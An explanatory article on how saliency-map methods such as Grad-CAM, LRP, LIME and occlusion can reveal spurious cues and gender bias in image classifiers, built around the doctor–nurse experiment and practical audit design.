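# Using saliency maps to detect spurious cues and bias in image classifiers

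## The doctor–nurse experiment

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its predictions match the labels on example photographs. Nobody writes down the rule the finished network uses to tell classes apart, or can read it directly from those numbers.

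A saliency map, or attribution map, gives a partial view of that rule. This heatmap shows how much each part of one photograph influenced the network's output for one class, called the target class. Auditors use saliency maps to check whether a classifier relies on evidence relevant to its task or on something that merely accompanied the label in the training photographs. For an occupation classifier, a stethoscope would be relevant evidence, while a hairstyle would merely accompany the label.

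This use of saliency maps became known through a small experiment in *Grad-CAM*, a paper first posted in 2016 by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues. The paper introduced a method that makes a coarse saliency map from the gradients and activations of a late layer of a network. Most of the paper covers how well the maps locate objects, whether they help people judge which of two networks is more reliable, and what they show about networks that caption images or answer questions about them. To show that the maps could also expose a biased dataset, the researchers took VGG-16, a network already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to tell doctors from nurses. They used the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine, divided into a training set and a validation set. For the final test, they used images with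 a controlled balance of men and women across the two classes.

The network did well on the validation images and scored 82% on the test. Its Grad-CAM maps fell on the person's face and hairstyle, and it mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues went back to the search results and found that 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. They added photographs of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and trained a new network, which scored 90%. In the examples they printed, its maps fell on the white coat, the stethoscope and the short sleeves.

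### What a network learns from correlated data

Training rewards a network only for a low average error on the training images, so identifying nurses by their long hair works as well as identifying them by their uniforms, as long as the answers match the labels. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the training procedure finds. They give the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Photos usually show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a network can do well in training by classifying the background, but it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

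In the search results for doctors and nurses, gender was the spurious cue, as grass was in the earlier example. If every image showed either a man or a woman, a rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right on 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses, or 85.5% overall, without using clothing or equipment. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the same rule would score 50%. The actual network scored 82%, so it must have combined gender cues with some real evidence of occupation. That is a more ordinary failing than accounts of the experiment sometimes suggest, and it is harder to spot.

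An image feature such as the grass is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. This definition depends on what counts as valid. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers tend to ask instead whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. Using hairstyle to identify nurses seems to fail on relevance and harm. But where most nurses are women, the correlation will hold quite well on new photographs, and many people would make the same guess. An auditor who calls hairstyle spurious is therefore making a judgement about what the task ought to be, and should say so.

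Unlike grass, gender is a sensitive attribute, meaning a socially significant characteristic, as are age and skin colour. The network received only pixels as input, so it could only pick up proxies for gender, which are features that carry information about gender without being gender, such as hair length. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of explanation methods, notes that discrimination can arise from explicit use of a sensitive attribute or from factors that correlate with it. With photographs, it usually arises from correlated factors.

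Proxies are also hard to remove. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) found that a model could still pick up cues of gender in photographs when the people's appearance was hidden and the backgrounds were left intact. These cues carried over between two large image datasets, COCO and OpenImages. A person looking at a heatmap will recognise a face or a haircut as a proxy more readily than these other cues.

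### Why the validation score hid the problem

The validation images came from the same search results as the training images, so they had the same surplus of male doctors and female nurses. Relying on gender therefore improves a network's validation accuracy. Won et al. (2025) create this situation deliberately in *SpurBreast*, using breast MRI scans. They select scans so that a feature such as ethnicity correlates with the tumour label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A network that exploits the correlation can then perform well in validation and much worse on the test data.

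Accuracy broken down by subgroup brings the trouble into view. A subgroup here is one combination of class and attribute, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) formally defines it, so the doctor–nurse task has four: male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. Subgroup accuracy is the share of correct predictions within one of them, and the lowest of the four figures is the worst-group accuracy:

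$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{\text{subgroups}} \frac{\text{correct predictions in the subgroup}}{\text{images in the subgroup}}$$

Researchers who work on spurious cues often treat this as the main score, because a model can have high average accuracy and still perform unacceptably on some subgroups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses it as the primary metric and reports average accuracy alongside it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) raises the same problem with averages, particularly for gender and race.

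Selvaraju and colleagues did not publish accuracies by subgroup, so the last column below describes an imaginary classifier based on their other figures. Its numbers were chosen so that it scores 82%, the real network's test accuracy, when all subgroups are the same size.

| | Share of class in the search results | Accuracy of a rule using gender alone | Accuracy of an imaginary mixed classifier |
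|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| Female doctors | 22% | 0% | 69% |
| Female nurses | 93% | 100% | 95% |
| Male nurses | 7% | 0% | 69% |
| Average, subgroups as in the search results | | 85.5% | 91% |
| Average, subgroups of equal size | | 50% | 82% |

The imaginary classifier would score 91% on validation images drawn from the search results, which would probably please its developers. On the balanced test it would score 82%. That drop understates the problem, because the classifier would misclassify 31% of female doctors and 5% of male doctors. A single accuracy figure on either test set would hide this gap by averaging over both groups.

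### Attention, reliance and unfairness

People who retell the experiment often conflate three claims: that the network attends to the face, that the face changes its decision, and that the result is unfair to some group. Each claim needs different evidence, and a saliency map directly addresses only the first.

Saying that a classifier "attends" to the face means that the map's high scores fall on the face when the target class is, say, "nurse". To establish this for the classifier, and not just for one photograph, an auditor needs maps for many images, chosen without regard to how the maps turn out. The auditor also needs to count how often the face scores highly, using a fixed rule for what counts as the face. The experiment provides example maps but no count.

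The natural way to test whether the network relies on the face is to edit the image. An auditor can take a photograph of a female doctor, replace her face and hair with a man's, leave the coat and stethoscope unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes from "nurse" to "doctor". If the prediction stays the same across many such edited images, the network does not rely much on the face, even if the saliency map highlights it brightly.

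Elsewhere in the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps agree with the results of an intervention. They masked patches of an image one at a time, recorded how far the class score fell, and compared these falls with the Grad-CAM map. Over 2,510 photographs of everyday objects, the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means that both methods put the patches in the same order and 0 means no relation. Guided Backpropagation, an older method of making saliency maps, reached 0.168. Grad-CAM was therefore a better guide than Guided Backpropagation to what changes a network's output, but its maps still matched the masking results only loosely.

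The experiment gives decent but indirect evidence that the first network relied on something associated with gender. The network's errors correlated with gender, and accuracy rose by eight points after the researchers weakened the link between gender and label. A larger training set cannot explain the gain, because the number of images per class stayed the same. The results do not show that the network relied on the face in particular. Jewellery, posture, the cut of a uniform or the setting could have carried the same information, and the new training images differed from the old ones in more than the gender of the people in them.

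Unfairness concerns outcomes for groups of people, so showing it requires error rates for each subgroup and a standard for comparing them. The 2019 survey of explanation methods lists three common standards. Independence requires the classifier to give a label at the same rate to each group, so that it labels equal shares of men and women as doctors. Separation requires equal error rates among people who really belong to the same class, so that female doctors are as likely as male doctors to get the label "doctor". Sufficiency requires a prediction to be equally trustworthy for each group, so that the share of people labeled "doctor" who really are doctors is the same for women and men.

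A classifier can meet some of these standards and violate another. One that correctly labels all of 100 doctors and 100 nurses, with the same gender proportions as the search results, satisfies separation and sufficiency. But it labels 78 of the 85 men (92%) as doctors and only 22 of the 115 women (19%), which violates independence by a wide margin. Its saliency maps might still highlight only stethoscopes. Separation seems the most suitable of the three for recognising occupations, because it picks out female doctors whom the network mistakes for nurses, but the auditor has to make that choice because a heatmap can't show which standard to apply.

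Researchers on fairness have made the same complaint about explanation methods in general. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) observes that even when an explanation assigns an importance score to a sensitive attribute, it is unclear how to interpret the score. When the attribute is not an input, as in image classification, the explanation has no explicit entry for it and tells the user little about fairness. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) describes explanations as unreliable indicators of fairness, partly because developers can train a model to hide discriminatory behaviour from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explanations that an auditor produces after training, with access only to a model's inputs and outputs, cannot reliably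 certify that the model is fair. That last objection does not strictly apply to Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, but Grad-CAM still has the more basic limitation that it highlights locations in an image and does not measure error rates.

### How much the original experiment supports

Selvaraju and colleagues called their result a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one. They worked in a sensible order. They used the maps to identify a plausible fault, counted the men and women in the search results and found a matching imbalance, and then changed the data, after which accuracy improved.

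The published evidence for anything stronger is thin. The experiment compares one network before the correction with one after it, and the researchers illustrated the difference with a few selected photographs on which they drew boxes by hand, red for wrong focus and green for right. They did not report how many of the first network's maps fell on faces, or how many of the second's still did, so a reader cannot tell whether the focus shifted generally or only in a few well-chosen cases. (A later replication, *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), did count its maps.) With only one pair of networks, some of the change could also come from ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers described the validation score only as good and did not publish it. They had also controlled the test set for gender, so they evidently had it in mind as a possible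 problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that maps would lead an auditor to a cue that nobody suspected.

Selvaraju and colleagues counted short sleeves among the right regions, along with the coat and the stethoscope, understandably, since sleeves are part of the clothing and not the body. But short sleeves do not make someone a nurse. If women in the photographs wear short-sleeved tunics more often than men do, sleeve length is a proxy for gender, and the second network may have kept some of the old bias even though its heatmaps look acceptable. If junior staff wear short sleeves and senior staff wear coats, sleeve length is a proxy for rank, and the network is likely to classify a doctor in surgical scrubs as a nurse. Balancing men and women within each class weakens the link with gender but not the link with rank. An auditor could test for both by comparing accuracy for doctors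 with and without coats, separately for men and women.

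## Computing a saliency map

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, such as the VGG-16 network they trained on images of doctors and nurses. A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer applies many small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour. Late layers detect larger patterns, such as parts of objects, but on a coarser grid, which is 14 by 14 cells at the end of VGG-16. The network then merges all the activations into one score per class, which discards the information about location. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because they contain the most meaningful patterns and still show where those patterns are in the image.

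### Grad-CAM step by step

The auditor chooses a target class $c$, such as "nurse", and runs the photograph through the network. This forward pass yields the class score $y^c$ and the feature maps $A^k$, where $k$ numbers the filters. Grad-CAM uses the score before the network converts it into a probability.

Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, then gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation, $g_{ij}^k = \partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$. This is the rate at which the nurse score would rise if the activation of filter $k$ at row $i$, column $j$ rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map gives that map a single weight:

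$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k$$

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

The result has the same coarse grid as the feature maps. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph by filling in values between neighbouring cells, and a colour scale turns it into a heatmap.

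Suppose a network has a 2 by 2 grid and only two filters, one for faces and one for coats. In a photograph of a nurse, the face filter has an activation of 4 in the top left cell, and the coat filter has an activation of 3 in each bottom cell. The gradients of the nurse score with respect to the four cells of the face map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the face weight is their average, 0.5. The coat weight is 0.1. A second network has the same activations, but its weights are 0.1 for the face and 0.6 for the coat.

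| Cell | Face activation | Coat activation | Map with weights 0.5 and 0.1 | Map with weights 0.1 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Both networks detect the face and the coat equally well. The maps differ because the nurse score depends mostly on the face in the first network and mostly on the coat in the second.

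The averaging step simplifies by giving a filter the same weight everywhere in the image. This loses nothing in networks that average each feature map and combine the averages linearly, where Grad-CAM gives the same map as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). VGG-16 has a more complicated final stage, so its Grad-CAM maps are approximations. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, also tried a variant, HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the example above, HiResCAM would score the face cell 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 instead of 2.0.

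### Target class and sign

A saliency map is computed for one target class, and changing the class can change which region is highlighted. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. If a classifier labels a female doctor a nurse, an auditor should therefore compute at least two maps, one for "nurse" and one for "doctor".

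Even two maps can miss the cue, because Grad-CAM discards negative values. Suppose that in the first invented network a woman's face lowers the doctor score, giving the face a weight of −0.5 for the target class "doctor", while the coat weight is still 0.1. The face cell now totals −2.0 and each coat cell 0.3. Grad-CAM replaces the −2.0 with zero, so the map shows only the coat. An auditor looking only at this map would conclude that the network recognises doctors by their clothing, even though the face has by far the largest effect on the score.

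Selvaraju and colleagues had a sensible reason for discarding negative values. They wanted to locate objects, and negative cells probably belong to some other object in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the error in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. But an auditor often needs to know what counts against a class, and the same researchers offer a way to find out. They reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging:

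$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \left(-g_{ij}^k\right)$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. The resulting map marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the target class. In the example, the negated-gradient map for "doctor" has a value of 2.0 on the face and zero on the coat.

When a network has separate scores for "nurse" and "doctor", its decision depends only on the difference between them. A face that adds 2.0 to both scores will look important in both maps but have no effect on the decision. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the nurse score minus the doctor score as the target, because Grad-CAM works for any quantity that has a gradient.

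Many two-class models have just one output, a number $z$ that means "nurse" when it is above zero and "doctor" when it is below. Standard Grad-CAM explains what raises $z$. For a photograph that the model labels "doctor", it therefore marks the evidence for "nurse", the class that the model rejected. Zhang and colleagues correct this by taking the gradient of the absolute value of $z$:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial |z|}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

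This reverses the gradients when $z$ is negative and leaves them unchanged when $z$ is positive, so it amounts to using the negated-gradient map whenever the model predicts the negative class. Leaving out the division by $Z$ only rescales the map. Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on a network that recognises 40 facial attributes, such as eyeglasses, in photographs of celebrities. They show examples for four attributes in which the network predicted that the attribute was absent. The uncorrected maps highlighted unrelated regions, while the corrected maps highlighted the part of the face where the attribute would be.

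A corrected map can still be blank. The output $z$ includes a constant that is the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any location in it. If a network predicts "doctor" mainly because this constant is negative, a heatmap may have nothing to mark. Zhang and colleagues found such blank maps for the more common answer in a network trained on unbalanced data.

Other methods produce positive and negative values for individual pixels, and researchers often take absolute values before displaying them. This keeps the woman's face visible in the doctor map but hides that the face lowers the score. Displaying positive and negative values in different colours would show both.

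### Layer, resolution and colour scale

Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from VGG-16 and an older network, AlexNet, became steadily worse at locating the target class as they used earlier layers, even though those layers have finer grids that could give a sharper map. Filters in early layers detect edges and textures that many classes share.

Using the last layer makes the map coarse. Zhang and colleagues note that in ResNet-50, a common convolutional network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the final grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. In a photograph of a person from the waist up, one square could easily contain both the chin and the collar. Grad-CAM gives that square a single number, so the map can't show how much each contributed.

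Enlarging the map blurs the boundary further, even where the grid separates the two regions. Suppose a face cell with a score of 2.0 sits directly above a coat cell with a score of 0.3. Interpolation places each score at the centre of its square and changes the value linearly between centres. On the border between the squares, the enlarged map has a value of 1.15. Eight pixels below the border, where the collar might be, the value is still 0.73, more than twice the coat cell's score. An auditor might report that the network uses the collar, although the high value there comes from the face cell. Each activation in a late layer also depends on a larger area of the photograph than the square beneath it, so the true source could be even further away.

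Thin objects can disappear entirely from a map. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network that outlines objects, and in one failed example the maps missed some bicycles, which the researchers attributed to the 14 by 14 grid. The tube of a stethoscope poses the same problem. In another failure, the maps for two people covered their faces but not their clothes, perhaps because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. Weak heat on a uniform is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use it.

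Colour scaling affects how strong the evidence looks. The usual procedure, min–max scaling, stretches every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$L'_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

Dividing each map by its highest score turns scores of 2.0 for the face and 0.3 for the coat into 1 and 0.15. Scores of 0.02 and 0.003 become the same two values, so the two heatmaps look identical. In the doctor map from which Grad-CAM removed the face, scaling raises the coat's 0.3 to 1 and colors it the brightest red. A bright map also doesn't show that the network assigns the class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, and the maps for the dog and cat classes still marked the animals. Anyone comparing maps from two models or two photographs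 needs the unscaled values, or at least the class scores.

### Gradients, relevance and hidden patches

The oldest alternative to Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel of the photograph. This input gradient has a value for every pixel, so in principle it can separate a chin from a collar. However, as Fel (2024) explains in *Sparks of Explainability*, it measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, and the maps tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the photograph, each with random disturbances added. Both methods suit a quick look at fine detail. Some related methods barely respond to the target class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", which would make it useless for comparing "nurse" with "doctor".

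Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $x_0$, often entirely black, and changes it gradually into the photograph $x$. It adds up the gradients $\nabla F_c$ of the class score along the way and multiplies the total by the change in each pixel:

$$M(x) = (x - x_0)\int_0^1 \nabla F_c\big(x_0 + t(x - x_0)\big)\,dt$$

The values for all pixels sum to the difference between the photograph's class score and the baseline's, so an auditor can divide that difference among the face, the hair and the clothing. The choice of baseline can distort the division, though. With a black baseline, a black pixel is the same in both images, so its value is zero however much the network depends on it. Black hair would get almost no credit, and a white coat could get a lot. An auditor should repeat the calculation with a different baseline before comparing people with dark and light hair or skin.

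Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the class score, but it works backwards through the network. In the simplest version, each unit passes its share of the score to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance $R_p$ of the pixels adds up to the output:

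$$\sum_p R_p = F_c(x)$$

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) stress in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that LRP explains the output itself, while gradients explain how the output varies with small changes to the image. LRP gives detailed maps and needs no baseline image, but it requires working out a suitable rule for each type of layer.

All these methods need access to the inside of the network, but LIME needs only its predictions, so an auditor can use it on a company's classifier without seeing how the classifier works internally. LIME divides the photograph into segments of similar colour and texture, hides random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the class score from which segments are visible. Each segment's weight in the linear model becomes its score on the map. The segments tend to follow visible edges,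 so the face and the coat have a fair chance of being in different segments. The results depend on the segmentation and on the random selections.

Occlusion is an even simpler method, in which an auditor covers part of the image with a grey or black square and measures how the class score changes. If hiding a region raises the score, that region counted against the class. The size of the square affects how sharp or smooth the map is. Selvaraju and colleagues, who compared occlusion with Grad-CAM, tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 as a compromise.

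Computing a saliency map by hiding parts of an image takes time. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on a single graphics processor. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, Integrated Gradients 0.48 seconds, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds. For 1,000 photographs, that is under half a minute with Grad-CAM and about three hours with occlusion, which is short enough for most audits.

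A more serious objection is that the network may react to the grey square itself, as well as to the loss of the information it covers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50 classified a partly masked corgi as a doormat and a partly masked brambling, a small bird, as a crossword puzzle. Likewise, if the nurse score falls after an auditor covers the face, the fall could come partly from how unusual a person with a grey square over the face looks.

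### How closely Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion

The rank correlation of 0.254 that Selvaraju and colleagues measured between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps over 2,510 images is low. If the scores from both methods were roughly normally distributed, this correlation would mean that they agree on which of two random patches matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. CAM reached 0.208, and the best result in the comparison, from multiplying Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, was only 0.261.

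Some of the disagreement is probably harmless. Large parts of most photographs hardly affect the score, so the order in which a method ranks them is close to arbitrary, and Grad-CAM sets many cells to exactly zero. The two methods could therefore agree on the highest-scoring region and still have a low correlation over the whole image. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, for the reasons above. The photographs showed everyday objects, and the correlation may be different for faces and uniforms.

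Still, an auditor shouldn't read much into small differences within a Grad-CAM map. If the hair scores slightly higher than the collar in one photograph, that is almost no evidence that the network depends more on hair. A large difference that recurs over hundreds of photographs is more informative because random errors tend to cancel out, but it could still come from a systematic error, such as heat spilling from the chin to the collar.

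Maps also vary between networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps of the same images across several network designs and found low to moderate correlations on average, with strong agreement for some images and weak agreement for others. An auditor who replaces a classifier with one of a different design should compute new maps.

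### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A common model, ViT-B/16, makes 196 tokens from patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its layers pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, and an extra class token collects the information for the final prediction.

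This design allows a cleaner form of occlusion. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a transformer accepts any number of tokens, so an auditor can delete one without putting anything in its place. Kang and colleagues define the influence of token $k$ as the fall in the model's confidence in the correct class when they remove that token:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

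Repeating this for every token takes 197 runs of the model and gives a 14 by 14 map. Each value is signed and comes from an actual intervention.

Kang and colleagues compared token-removal maps with Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet photographs. They hid the 20 patches that each method ranked highest and measured the loss of confidence. For a ViT-B/16 trained in the ordinary way on labelled images, the average loss was 0.20 with token removal and 0.11 with Grad-CAM. Two versions with different training gave similar ratios. This test favours token removal, which ranks patches by almost the same quantity that the test measures. To avoid that problem, they also used each kind of map to calculate the ratio of influence outside the labelled object to influence inside it for each photograph. The correlation between the two sets of ratios ranged from about zero to 0.33, so the two methods would often lead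 to different conclusions about whether these models rely on the background.

Removing one token at a time can understate the importance of a face. A face may cover a dozen patches, and if any one of them is missing, the others can still reveal the person's apparent gender. Each token then seems unimportant, even if removing the whole face would change the prediction. An auditor can check for this by removing all the face's tokens together.

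Grad-CAM needs adjustment for transformers. In ViT-B/16, only the class token feeds the final prediction, so the gradients for the other tokens in the last layer are zero and a map from that layer would be empty. Nishankar and colleagues instead took the values that enter the last block of layers and arranged them in a grid. They tested how well maps from eight networks locate objects in 1,000 images. The first column of figures below gives the share of images in which the map's hottest point fell inside a box around the object, and the second gives the share of the map's total heat that fell inside the object's exact outline.

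| Network | Type | Hottest point inside the box | Heat inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Attention within local windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention, a cheaper approximation | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random point or map | | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The box is easy to hit because the objects are large and central. By the stricter measure, Grad-CAM put only a little over half of its saliency on the object even where it worked well, and on EfficientViT-B2 it was not far above chance. No method was best everywhere. The rankings of methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was just 0.17. A recommendation based on convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence of which method will work on a transformer.

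These scores reward maps that highlight the labelled object, whether or not the network used it. Fel gives the example of a network that recognises cats by the grass around them, where a correct map would mark the grass and fail the test. But the failure on EfficientViT-B2 is hard to explain this way, because several other methods placed their hottest point on the object in about 90% of the images for the same network.

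The cause of that failure is disputed. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) says that linear attention leaves no final grid of features for Grad-CAM to use. The earlier benchmark, which has the same lead author, reports that a check of the network found a normal 7 by 7 grid, and it attributes the failure to linear attention spreading information from the whole image into every cell. The benchmark's explanation seems more likely because it rests on a direct inspection of the grid and on a measurement showing that the features were unusually even across the image.

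Attention rollout, a method specific to transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information reaches the class token. It is a poor choice for auditing bias because it never uses a class score, so its map is the same for "nurse" and "doctor". In the benchmark, the map's hottest point was inside the box for only 64% of images, barely better than chance. A newer method, BiCAM, keeps the evidence both for and against a class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested it by blanking out patches from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measuring the gap between the model's two performance curves. On ImageNet, the paper reports 0.382 for BiCAM, 0.369 for the best of three older methods and 0.269 for attention rollout. The gain over the best older method is small, but an auditor may still want the evidence against a class.

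LRP has no published rules for merging patches or restricting attention to local windows, which some transformers do. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues applied an existing version of LRP to five such networks, using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The total relevance either fell to zero partway through the network or grew to several times its proper value, but the maps still looked reasonable and located objects well. The researchers fixed this by breaking each network into four basic types of operation and giving each type a rule that preserves the total. Auditors who use LRP on a new type of network can check for the fault by adding up the relevance of all the pixels and comparing the sum with the class score.

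## Choosing test images and measuring what the map marks

To show that a classifier tends to use faces, an auditor needs saliency maps of many photographs and a fixed rule for reading them. The photographs and the rule can each determine the result, so the auditor should choose both before looking at any maps.

### Images for every combination of class and attribute

The test set needs photographs of every subgroup, including those that were rare in training. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal collected 200 images for each of eight subgroups of doctors and nurses, one for each combination of occupation, gender and skin colour. They removed stylised images and any that showed both a man and a woman. Each further attribute with two values doubles the number of subgroups, so dividing these eight by two age bands would make 16.

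The number of photographs in a subgroup limits how precisely an auditor can estimate how often the maps mark a feature. Suppose the maps mark the face in 20% of the photographs from one subgroup. With 50 photographs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%, and with 200 it runs from about 14% to 26%. Fifty photographs per subgroup would be enough to detect a large difference between male and female doctors, but not a difference of ten percentage points.

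The subgroups should also match in framing. If the female nurses appear in close-up and the male doctors at full length, the women's faces fill more of the picture, so more of the map's heat will fall on them even if the network doesn't use gender.

Photographs chosen by the model's score may not represent the whole group. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, studied a network that predicts whether annotators had called a celebrity "attractive". For each of four subgroups by age and gender, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the 64 photographs with the highest scores. They caution that these averages describe only the selected photographs. An auditor who did the same with nurses would see only the women and men with the highest nurse scores, and would miss the male nurses the network misclassifies as doctors. A random sample from each subgroup avoids this.

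### Labelling perceived gender

Gender labels on photographs usually record perceived gender, because whoever assigns them doesn't ask the people shown. CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, has a yes-or-no label "male", with no option for non-binary people. Park and He note that its documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels, how they resolved ambiguous cases or how consistent they were. Some collections offer a third category. FACET's occupation photographs, for example, are labelled male, female or non-binary, according to *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026).

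Using only two gender categories can also hide the fault the audit is meant to find. If annotators judge gender partly by hair, they may label a long-haired male nurse as a woman. When the classifier correctly calls him a nurse because of his hair, the auditor counts a success for female nurses, and the accuracy for male nurses is measured on men with short hair. Software that assigns the labels could make the same mistake. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort faces by apparent gender, and described the result as coarse and noisy. It would be better to have several people label each photograph, keep an "unclear" category, and record hair length separately so the auditor can compare long-haired and short-haired men.

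### Region masks and a written list

A region mask marks which pixels belong to the face, the hair, the clothing or a piece of equipment. Drawing masks by hand is slow, but some image collections already include them. CelebAMask-HQ has masks for 19 categories, such as hair, nose and jewellery, on 30,000 of the CelebA photographs. Software can also produce masks. Datta and colleagues used a face parser, a network trained to outline the parts of a face, and *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) used Segment Anything 3, a general model for outlining objects. An auditor should check a sample of automatic masks in each subgroup. If the software often missed short hair, for example, the audit would count heat on men's hair as background.

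Outlines are better than rectangular boxes. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) points out that a box around a thin, slanted object also contains a lot of background. A box around a stethoscope, for example, would contain much of the coat and perhaps the chin.

The auditor then needs to decide which regions are suspect. Tong and Kagal recommend that experts draw up a list for the particular task, setting out which features go with gender, skin colour and so on, and including proxies such as footwear and accessories. For gender, their own list had the face, head, hair and gender-specific headwear. A fuller list for doctors and nurses might look like this:

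| Region | Status in an audit for gender | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face, hair | Suspect | Indicates gender but not occupation |
| Hijab | Suspect | Worn by women |
| Surgical cap | Acceptable | Worn by both men and women, and evidence of medical work |
| Stethoscope, white coat | Acceptable, if equally common among men and women in each class | Evidence of medical work |
| Sleeves, jewellery, shoes | Undecided | Depends on how often men and women in each class wear them |

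The hijab and the surgical cap show why the list has to name objects as well as places. Both cover the hair, so a single mask for "head" would not distinguish heat on one from heat on the other. Tong and Kagal classed the hijab as a proxy for gender and the surgical cap, which both men and women wear, as neutral. That seems right for gender, but a hijab is also a proxy for religion, so an audit should record it separately. Heat on a surgical cap is harder to interpret than their rule suggests, because on a coarse map it may have spilled over from the forehead, or the network may be responding to the absence of long hair.

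The last item to write down is how much overlap counts. Suppose an average of 30% of the heat falls on the face for female nurses and 24% for male nurses. If a map "marks the face" when at least 25% of the heat falls there, the typical woman's map passes and the typical man's doesn't. At a threshold of 35%, neither passes. Someone who has already seen the maps can choose the threshold that gives the answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing. Tong and Kagal advise setting the threshold independently of the attribute in question, so that the same standard applies to men and women. An auditor with no basis for choosing a number can use a few pilot photographs kept out of the audit to help set one, and can also report the result at several thresholds.

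### Coding by eye and the pointing game

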